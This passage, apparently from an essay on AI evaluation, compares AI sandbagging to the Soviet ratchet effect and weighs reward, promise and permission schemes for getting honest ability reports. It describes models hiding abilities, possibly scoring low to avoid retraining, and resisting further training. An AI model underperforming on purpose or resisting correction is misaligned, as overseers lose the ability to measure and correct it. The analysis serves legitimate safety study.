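The protection that other workers provide is also hard to reproduce with AI systems. Copies of one system have the same abilities, so once one copy reveals a skill, the developer knows that all of them have it. Successive systems are more like separate workers, because the developer doesn't know what next year's system will be able to do. If that system learned from its training data that the developer had broken promises to earlier ones, it might hide its abilities. That risk would give the developer a reason to keep its word, but only if later systems learn about broken promises and respond to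 them. There is no known test of whether they do.

It is equally unclear what a developer could offer. Models have responded little to promises of pay. A guarantee against retraining might appeal to a model like o3, if it did score low to protect its knowledge. But the developer might regret the guarantee if it later found that the model was dangerous.

During training, the developer can do something much simpler and change the reward. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents don't have to cost money and have no natural upper limit. A developer could use the Soviet scheme by asking a system to predict how many of 200 problems it will solve, then scoring the prediction and the result with the same three rates. If the return credited to each test excludes rewards from later tests, the ratchet effect doesn't come back when the next tentative target rises.

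Even if the credited return includes later targets, the developer can make up for the lost incentive by setting a larger reward. This is easier than raising the steelworks manager's bonus rate, which would have exposed him to much more risk. But a larger reward also strengthens the incentive to cheat.

Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer could reward several agents for accurate reports about one another. If different types of agent hold different beliefs about the others, the designer can in theory get any behaviour the agents are capable of. This result is a benchmark, because it depends on unlimited rewards and doesn't rule out the agents coordinating on a different outcome.

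A more basic limit on controlling the reward is that a developer can't reward an ability the system never shows. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to hold back could resist further training in this way.

After training, the developer can no longer rely on the reward number to influence the system, because its behavior depends on what it has learned to pursue. Permissions may still influence a system that wants more freedom to act. But if more capable systems are also more biased, granting wider permissions in return for honest scores would give the most freedom to the systems that need the tightest limits.
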